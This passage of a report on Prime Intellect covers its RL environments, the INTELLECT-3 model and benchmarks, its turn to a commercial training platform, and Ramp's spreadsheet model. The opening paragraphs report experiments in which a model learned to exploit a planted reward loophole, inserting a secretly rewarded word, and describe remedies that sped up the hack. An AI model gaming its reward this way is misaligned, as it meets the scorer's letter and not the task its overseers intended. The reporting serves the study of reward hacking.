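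The hack also eventually took hold when the rewarded word was initially rare. In a separate test with stories about an ancient forest, 100 steps of secret rewards raised the share of the model's attempts containing "Tuesday" from 0.16 percent to 47.7 percent. Two obvious remedies sped up the hack. Banning the letter "v", which "silver" contains, did so because it also made the visible task harder. Telling the model not to write about metals made the hack take off at step 41 instead of step 64, perhaps because the instruction introduced metals into the prompt.

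A reviewer therefore cannot approve a Hub environment permanently. A task that is moderately difficult for one model will be trivial for a stronger one, and a harmless loophole may then become the easiest way to gain reward. The experiments do not show how common loopholes are on the Hub, since the company planted this one itself. They also used very small models, and the effect may depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that an independent team, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, found reward hacking harder to produce through RL than it had expected. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field lacks reliable ways to measure reward hacking at scale.

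### INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect had promised that the Hub's environments would feed into its next model, and it released INTELLECT-3 on November 26, 2025. The model has 106 billion parameters in a "mixture-of-experts" design, which activates only about 12 billion of them for any one token. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Fine-tuning, RL and the preparatory experiments together took two months on 512 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The GPUs were in one cluster of 64 servers, connected at 400 gigabits per second by InfiniBand, a fast data-center network.

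Fine-tuning drew on about 220 billion tokens of worked examples. The two main sources, collections from NVIDIA and a group called AM, both contained reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. RL then used six kinds of environment:

| Environment | RL tasks | How the environment scores an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 21,200 | Compares the answer with the known one; a second model rechecks answers marked wrong |
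| Programming | 8,600 | Runs the code on up to 15 test cases |
| Science | 29,300 | Compares the answer with the known one, with help from a second model |
| Logic puzzles and games | 11,600 | Applies the rules of each of 29 puzzle types |
| Web research | 2,200 | Gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one |
| Software engineering | No count given | Runs the project's own tests after up to 200 turns of work |

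Excluding software engineering, these come to about 73,000 tasks, roughly a quarter as many as INTELLECT-2 had, but they cover a much wider range of skills. For most of the problems, the company measured how often a small model solved each one and used the results to remove easy ones. During RL, as in INTELLECT-2, the software discarded problems on which every attempt got the same score.

The RL run used 60 of the 64 servers, 44 to generate rollouts and 16 to update the model. Batches were the same size as in INTELLECT-2, and a step took about 25 minutes. The main change was that the rollout servers paused in the middle of an answer to load new weights and then continued, instead of finishing the rollout first. A single answer could therefore contain text from several versions of the model, and the software discarded any rollout that involved more than eight. Without these mid-answer updates,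 a step took more than twice as long.

Senghaas and colleagues also found that the program that generated answers and the program that trained the model could disagree about how likely a token was, even with identical weights. Left alone, the mismatch could crash a run after several days. Their algorithm therefore calculates a ratio for every token:

r = probability in the training program / probability in the generating program

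If r is between 0.5 and 5, the algorithm multiplies the token's effect on the update by r. Otherwise, it ignores the token. It also drops an entire rollout if r falls below a much lower limit for any token in it.

### A good model for its size in late 2025

Prime Intellect tested INTELLECT-3 and rival models with its own public versions of the benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very hard questions from many disciplines, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

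| Benchmark | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS 120B | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 75.8 | 92.0 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 77.7 | 90.3 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 73.0 | 71.6 |
| GPQA | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| HLE | 14.6 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 17.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.9 | 73.9 | 67.1 | 83.1 | 84.6 |

GLM-4.5-Air is the most useful comparison, because Z.ai made it from the same base model with its own post-training. INTELLECT-3 scores higher on all six tests. It leads by about six points on AIME, or two of the 30 problems, and by nearly eight points on the programming test. These leads are much better evidence of successful post-training than the tiny gains of INTELLECT-2. The eight-point lead on MMLU-Pro is less certain. GLM-4.5-Air trails the larger GLM-4.5 by almost ten points on that test but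 by no more than four on the others, and GLM-4.5's MMLU-Pro score came from an outside evaluator.

Senghaas and colleagues write that INTELLECT-3 beats open models of its size "across the board", but in their own table OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a model of similar size, scores slightly higher on LiveCodeBench and almost three points higher on GPQA. INTELLECT-3 beats the much larger DeepSeek v3.2 only on the two AIME tests. The table has no test of agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, although Prime Intellect had set out in August to build a leading open model for that kind of work.

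Open-weight models have since been trained at a much larger scale. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0*, published on December 4, 2026, describes RL for a three-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 10,000 AI chips, about 28 times as many parameters and 20 times as many chips as INTELLECT-3. MiniMax reports that the resulting model, M4, set a new state of the art among open-weight models in coding and long agentic tasks.

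INTELLECT-3 is only weak evidence that environments were the bottleneck. Scores were still rising when the RL run ended, and Senghaas and colleagues concluded that more RL computation would have produced large gains. They had also used "only a small slice" of the Hub. The run was therefore limited by training time, not environments, although more agentic environments might have made further training more valuable.

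INTELLECT-3 also did little to test crowdsourcing. Prime Intellect published all the RL environments listed in the report under its own name and took most of their tasks from existing research datasets. Fine-tuning included 38,400 examples that R1 had generated in other environments from the Hub, but these made up less than 1 percent of the fine-tuning tokens.

### The charge of centralization

Prime Intellect had set out to train models on scattered machines with many owners. While INTELLECT-3 was in training, WIRED reported that the model would be trained on varied hardware in different locations, which matched the distributed run the company had announced in June. Prime Intellect instead trained the finished model on identical GPUs on one fast network, and no outsider contributed computing power. Prime Intellect's release post, *INTELLECT-3*, does not explain the change.

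The model also depended on other labs. Z.ai had done the pretraining, by far the most expensive part of making most models, and DeepSeek's R1 had generated much of the reasoning in the fine-tuning data. INTELLECT-2 had also started from another company's model, Alibaba's, but INTELLECT-1 was trained from scratch. Prime Intellect's recipe now needs companies like Z.ai to keep releasing base models.

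Prime Intellect can point to technical continuity in its defense. It traces INTELLECT-3's asynchronous design to INTELLECT-2, which needed it because connections were slow. Separating rollouts from training also helped inside a data center, because long agentic tasks finish at very different times and a synchronous system has to wait for the slowest. Senghaas and colleagues report that the software can also generate rollouts on several clusters at once.

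A rough calculation suggests that slow connections alone did not force the company onto one cluster. At 2 bytes per parameter, INTELLECT-3's weights are 212 gigabytes. Sending them at the average speed of INTELLECT-2's broadcasts would take 48 minutes, or about two training steps, and the software tolerated a delay of several steps. Memory was a bigger obstacle for volunteers. Four RTX 3090 gaming cards, which were enough for INTELLECT-2, have a total of 96 gigabytes, less than half the size of INTELLECT-3's weights.

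Agentic tasks also make volunteers' work harder to verify. TOPLOC can confirm that the right model wrote an answer, but a validator would have to rerun each command in a sandbox to check that a volunteer's machine had reported the real result. The company ran over 4,000 sandboxes at once for the programming tasks alone. These are plausible reasons to keep volunteers out, but they don't explain why the company didn't spread the rollouts over several professional data centers.

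Openness is the other part of the defense. Prime Intellect released the model, the training software and the environments under the permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses, and published its datasets, evaluations and training settings. A university or company with enough GPUs can repeat the post-training, change it or apply it to another base model. According to an announcement on the website of Intel Capital, one of the company's investors, pretraining had concentrated frontier AI "in a handful of labs", and RL "breaks that open" because companies can train models on their own products.

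This only partly answers the complaint about borrowed pretraining. A company that post-trains an open model gains control over how the model behaves in its product, but it still depends on the few labs that can afford to pretrain such models and choose to release them. Openness also does not replace what the Masterplan promised. Anyone may copy INTELLECT-3, but the people who wrote environments for the Hub received bounties and stipends rather than a share in the model or a vote on its use.

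The only successor so far, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1* (2025), is the same model with additional RL training on math, coding, software engineering and agentic tasks. Its model card gives no benchmark scores showing how much this helped. Prime Intellect's blog index, which runs to June 2026, lists no new INTELLECT model after November 2025. Most of the company's announcements in those months are about tools and partnerships that help other organizations train their own models.

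## From open AGI to a commercial training platform

Prime Intellect already had a commercial business, renting out GPUs, before it trained its first large model. At the company's launch, Fortune (2024) reported that it hoped to offer affordable computing to startups and researchers without industrial-size data centers. Over the next two and a half years, the company changed the larger purpose it gave for this business and the people it made promises to.

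| Date | Phrase and where it appeared | What it promised | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | "Collective ownership", founding post | A share in jointly trained models and a say in running them | People who contribute computing power, code or money |
| October 2024 | "Open source AGI", INTELLECT-1 launch | General-purpose AI that anyone can download and change | The public |
| March 2025 | "Peer-to-peer protocol", reports on a funding round | A network for creating and sharing AI together | Members of the network |
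| August 2025 | "Open AGI", Environments Hub launch | The same open AI, reached through shared RL environments | Developers who write and use environments |
| October and November 2025 | "Open superintelligence", posts on environments and INTELLECT-3 | Open models and the tools to train them | Researchers, startups and other companies |
| November 2026 | "Own Your Intelligence", homepage | A custom model under the customer's control | Paying companies |

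The first and last phrases are both about ownership, but of different kinds. Under the 2024 plan, many people would have held shares in the same model. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence*, its homepage as of November 30, 2026, offers each customer its own model. In the phrases about open AGI and open superintelligence, the company promises access instead, since anyone may use an open model without owning a share in it.

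### The February 2025 announcement

The peer-to-peer phrase is the hardest to trace because the company seems to have rewritten the post it came from. Prime Intellect's *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025) is dated February 28, 2025. A copy from April 30, 2026 announces $15 million from Founders Fund and others for a platform to "train, evaluate, and deploy agentic models". It doesn't mention a protocol or collective ownership.

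Reports from the time describe the company differently than the 2026 copy does. ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025), published the next day, describes Prime Intellect as building "a peer-to-peer protocol focused on computation and intelligence". An undated post on Binance Square, a social network for cryptocurrency users, has almost the same sentence and links to the company's announcement, so both probably paraphrase the original text. Another undated summary, by Crypto PM, has the heading "Scaling Open + Decentralized AI" where the 2026 copy has "Scaling Open + Democratized AI". It also lists plans for a decentralized model marketplace and revenue sharing with contributors. The 2026 copy instead lists plans for hosted evaluations and dedicated inference, which the company was selling or preparing to sell in 2026.

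The lists of investors differ too. ChainCatcher names Balaji Srinivasan of Network School, Sandeep Nailwal of the blockchain company Polygon and Brendan McCord of the Cosmos Institute, but the 2026 copy omits all three. They may be among the "many others" at the end of its list, and the research firm Sacra still lists Srinivasan and Nailwal as backers in its profile of Prime Intellect. Removing cryptocurrency names would explain the first two omissions but not McCord's, because the Cosmos Institute works on AI and philosophy.

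The comparison suggests that the text was later rewritten, but without a copy from 2025 it does not show when. The best clue is that Kryś and colleagues cited the peer-to-peer title in mid-2025, which suggests that the company changed at least the title after that. The 2026 copy still describes INTELLECT-1 as proof that "globally-distributed training can match centralized efficiency", so the company seems to have removed the promises to contributors but kept the technical history.

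The June 2026 index of Prime Intellect's blog does not include the founding post, in which the company first made those promises. The oldest entry is an explainer on distributed training from April 23, 2024, published one day after the founding post. A reader relying on the blog would conclude that the company had been building an "open superintelligence stack" since at least February 2025, and would find no post announcing the plan for shared ownership.

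### The ownership argument for RL

Prime Intellect's first reason for RL was that it suited slow connections, and its second was that open AI lacked RL environments. In *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, published in July 2026, the company gave a third reason, arguing that RL lets businesses outside the few big pretraining labs train and own their models.

Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) had made the case at greater length in February. The company argued that ChatGPT and Claude Code succeeded because OpenAI and Anthropic control both the model and the product, so they can use what happens in the product to improve the model. A company that rents a model through an API can change only the prompts and software around it. It also helps its supplier learn how its industry works, and the supplier may later become a competitor. Cursor, which makes an AI code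 editor, reduced this dependence by post-training its own model, using the editor as the environment.

Johannes Hagemann, the co-founder and chief technology officer, added in the interview with Sequoia Capital that as Claude Code becomes more popular, Anthropic has less reason to make its models work well for rival coding startups. This part of the argument is convincing, and it doesn't depend on RL being better than other kinds of training.

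Companies could already adapt open models with ordinary fine-tuning, but that requires examples of good work, which RL doesn't need. Will Brown, Prime Intellect's research lead, told Sequoia that RL lets a company use computing power in place of scarce expert data. This helps most where software can check the result, as in coding or bookkeeping, and least where quality is a matter of judgment.

The claim that RL breaks up the concentration of AI is weaker, because customers, like Prime Intellect itself, still depend on somebody else's pretraining. The argument also doesn't show that the resulting models will be open. Prime Intellect compares its approach to Linux, which anyone can copy, but in its funding post it tells companies that owning the training loop will give them a "compounding moat". A company that wants a moat has a strong reason to keep its model and environments private. If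 the plan works, it will probably lead to many private models built with open tools.

*Introducing Lab* still describes a future in which AI is "open and decentralized". In 2024, decentralization meant training one model on many people's machines, but in this post it means a market in which many companies compete with the big labs. Those companies could all train in the same data center, so the post's argument gives no reason for or against using scattered machines.

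### What the founders say about the change

In the Sequoia interview, apparently from early 2026, neither Hagemann nor Brown explains why the company left decentralized training. Hagemann comes closest when he describes large-scale pretraining as "where our history is coming from", but he is talking about a customer, Arcee AI, with which Prime Intellect had trained some very large mixture-of-experts models. The company had therefore not given up pretraining, although it had stopped pretraining its own INTELLECT models.

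The founders' stated worry has changed much less than their remedy. In 2024, Vincent Weisser complained that the Silicon Valley giants worked behind closed doors. When Sequoia asked Hagemann to describe a good future, he said that the big labs should not own all the value of AI and that "entrepreneurs and enterprises" needed the means to avoid being "steamrolled". When asked about the mission, Brown first cited open science, then the practical value of customizing models.

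Intel Capital, one of the company's investors, still sees a use for scattered hardware. In a July 2026 note, it explained that it invested partly because Prime Intellect can gather idle data-center capacity around the world, run RL across "fragmented GPU supply" and pass the savings on to customers. Decentralization here is a way to buy cheap computing, and the data centers would be paid for their GPUs but get no stake in the models.

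### Lab, Prime Inference and Model Factory

Prime Intellect sells RL training through a service called Lab. The company opened it to the public as a beta in February 2026, after a private test with more than 3,000 training runs, and made it generally available in May. According to Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab*, a run starts with a short configuration file that specifies a model, an environment and settings such as the number of steps. Lab then generates the rollouts, scores them with the customer's rubric and updates the model with prime-rl. The customer doesn't have to supply GPUs or manage a cluster.

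In its first version, Lab didn't retrain the whole model. It used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a square block of weights W with *d* rows and columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same size as W:

new weights = W + B × A

B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *d* columns. If *d* is 4,096 and *r* is 16, the block has about 16.8 million weights, but training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. Many customers can share one copy of the large model on the same GPUs, each with its own adapter. This let Prime Intellect charge for the tokens a run processed instead of for cluster time.

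That pricing did not last. In May, the company told customers they would no longer pay for reserved GPU time they didn't use. By October, according to Sacra's profile, the shared LoRA service had stopped taking new training runs. Customers now rented hosted training by the GPU-hour or took a dedicated cluster, and a beta feature let them retrain all of a model's weights. Full training gives them more control over the model, which fits the ownership argument, but they lose the cheaper shared arrangement.

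The models available on Lab also show how far it had moved from the INTELLECT series. INTELLECT-3 was available for training in February, but the 14 models available at the May release came from NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and Qwen (Alibaba's model family). They had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Prime Inference runs finished models for customers, who can pay per token to use open models or reserve capacity for their own. Its interface works with software written for OpenAI's API. Palazzolo describes this as a very crowded market and reports that Prime Intellect was buying a startup to speed up its inference.

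By the end of November 2026, the company was presenting training and inference together as Model Factory. A customer trains a model, deploys it and records the results, then turns the failures into new environments and trains again. This loop could improve a product quickly, but each new environment adds a risk of reward hacking.

The homepage gives an example from NVIDIA, which built 2,500 office-work tasks with Prime Intellect to train one of its Nemotron models. The RL run used 128 GPUs, more than INTELLECT-1 had at its peak, and raised the model's score on a workflow benchmark from 34.0 to 57.7 percent in about 11 hours.

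### Ramp's spreadsheet model

The company's main evidence for the ownership argument is Fast Ask, a model that finds information in spreadsheets for the finance company Ramp. Geist and Brown (2026) report in *Building Fast & Accurate Agents with Prime-RL Post Training* that the main agent in Ramp's spreadsheet editor spent 17.8 percent of its tool calls looking for data. About three-quarters of those calls were followed immediately by another read, which suggests that the agent often missed what it needed on the first attempt. Ramp wanted a small, fast model to do the searching, so it trained Fast Ask in Lab from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time.

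The environment consisted of invented business workbooks with 14 types of question. Because the workbooks were synthetic, the team could control the right answers exactly. It made the harder tasks difficult with irrelevant sheets, unreliable summaries and ambiguous identifiers. The model had three tools and at most 15 turns. One question asked for the net revenue of the South region from March to May 2025, in cents. In a successful attempt, the model:

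1. looked up the workbook's structure and noticed a sheet of monthly totals;
2. read three small parts of that sheet;
3. used Python to add up the relevant rows and answered 44164450, or $441,644.50.

This took five tool calls and 513 cells. The score for an attempt was:

reward = 1.0 × correct + 0.1 × efficient + 0.05 × concise

If each term runs from 0 to 1, a correct answer scores between 1 and 1.15, depending on how quickly and briefly the model reaches it. A wrong answer scores at most 0.15, so speed and brevity cannot make up for an error.

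Training took 100 steps and about 26 hours. At each step the model made 256 attempts, eight for each of 32 questions. Like INTELLECT-2, the run used GRPO and asynchronous RL, but the asynchrony was meant to handle slow tool calls rather than slow internet connections. The average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.8 in the first 40 steps and then leveled off.

Prime Intellect's *How Ramp Used RL to Beat Frontier Models at Spreadsheet Search* gives these results on questions held back from training. All the models ran without extended reasoning. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large models.

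| Model | Exactly correct (%) | Time relative to Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Ask | 66.25 | 1.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.88 | 1.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.38 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B before training | 56.25 | 1.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.88 | 1.00 |

Fast Ask took 27 percent less time than Opus but was about 5 percent slower than Haiku. The July funding post's description of it as "running 27% faster and far cheaper than Haiku" could wrongly suggest that it was faster than Haiku. Neither the case study nor Geist and Brown's article gives the prices behind the claim of lower cost.

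Fast Ask's lead over Opus in accuracy is uncertain. The case study gives no sample size, but all five percentages fit 160 scored attempts or a multiple of 160. With 160 attempts, the lead would be seven answers, which could easily be chance. The ten-point gain over the untrained model would be 16 answers, which is more persuasive but still not conclusive.

The test also favored Fast Ask, which had been trained for it. An answer counted only if its last line had the required format, and Geist and Brown attribute much of Fast Ask's improvement to learning that format and planning shorter searches. Some of Opus's errors may therefore have been formatting errors that a better prompt could fix. The questions came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the test doesn't measure how Fast Ask performs on real customers' workbooks. Brown works for Prime Intellect, so both accounts come from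 people with an interest in the result.

Despite these doubts, Fast Ask is a good example of where RL is useful to an ordinary company. The task is narrow, frequent and easy to check, and a small model learned it in about a day. Geist and Brown recommend leaving judgment to frontier models and training small ones for "narrow bottlenecks". A company that follows this advice owns the small model but may still depend on a frontier lab for its main agent, and Prime Intellect wants to free companies from that dependence.

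Ramp's co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, said the company had trained its own model "rather than wait on a better frontier model". The benefit of doing so depends partly on how long the wait would have been. Sacra warns that cheaper and more capable frontier models could weaken the case for customization. It also reports that OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning and will accept the last new jobs in January 2027. OpenAI's exit leaves more customers for companies like Prime Intellect, but it may also mean that demand was disappointing.

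### Free software, paid computing

Customers can do much of this without paying Prime Intellect. The prime-rl trainer, the verifiers library and the coding agent Prime Agent are open source, the Hub's community environments are public, and the INTELLECT models are free to download. The company charges for GPUs, hosted training, inference and sandboxes. A customer with its own cluster and engineers could run the same training software there, which makes the promise of independence more credible than it would be with a closed platform. Other customers would find it difficult to run the machines themselves.

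Radical Ventures led the $130 million July round that valued the company at $1 billion, according to Axios (2026), and the investment arms of NVIDIA, Intel and Dell took part. The round was about six times the total the company had raised before. Radical Ventures presented the investment as a bet that companies will choose to own their training loops instead of renting them.

Some of Prime Intellect's best-known customers are connected to its investors. Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* names ten customers, including NVIDIA. Four others (Ramp, Zapier, Flapping Airplanes and Standard Intelligence) appear beside the names of individual investors in Prime Intellect's announcement. Atiyeh, whom Prime Intellect quotes as a satisfied customer, is one of those investors. These people may have invested because they liked the product,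 but their praise is not independent evidence that it works.

Prime Intellect said in the funding post that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million "in under a year". Annualized revenue projects a recent period over a full year, so the company may not have earned that much in any twelve months. No published figure separates GPU rental revenue from training revenue. Sacra lists rental, training, inference and sandboxes as sources of revenue without saying how much each contributes, and describes the company as expanding beyond rental.

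A rough calculation suggests that training was the smaller part. Lab's total rose from 3,000 runs in February to just over 10,000 in May, a rate of about 30,000 a year. To bring in half of $100 million at that rate, customers would have had to pay an average of nearly $1,700 per run. Many runs were probably much cheaper, since users included students and hobbyists trying small models, although a few large corporate contracts could change the result. The switch to hourly billing has also made training harder to distinguish from GPU rental, because a customer who pays for hosted training is now renting GPUs with the training software already running on them.
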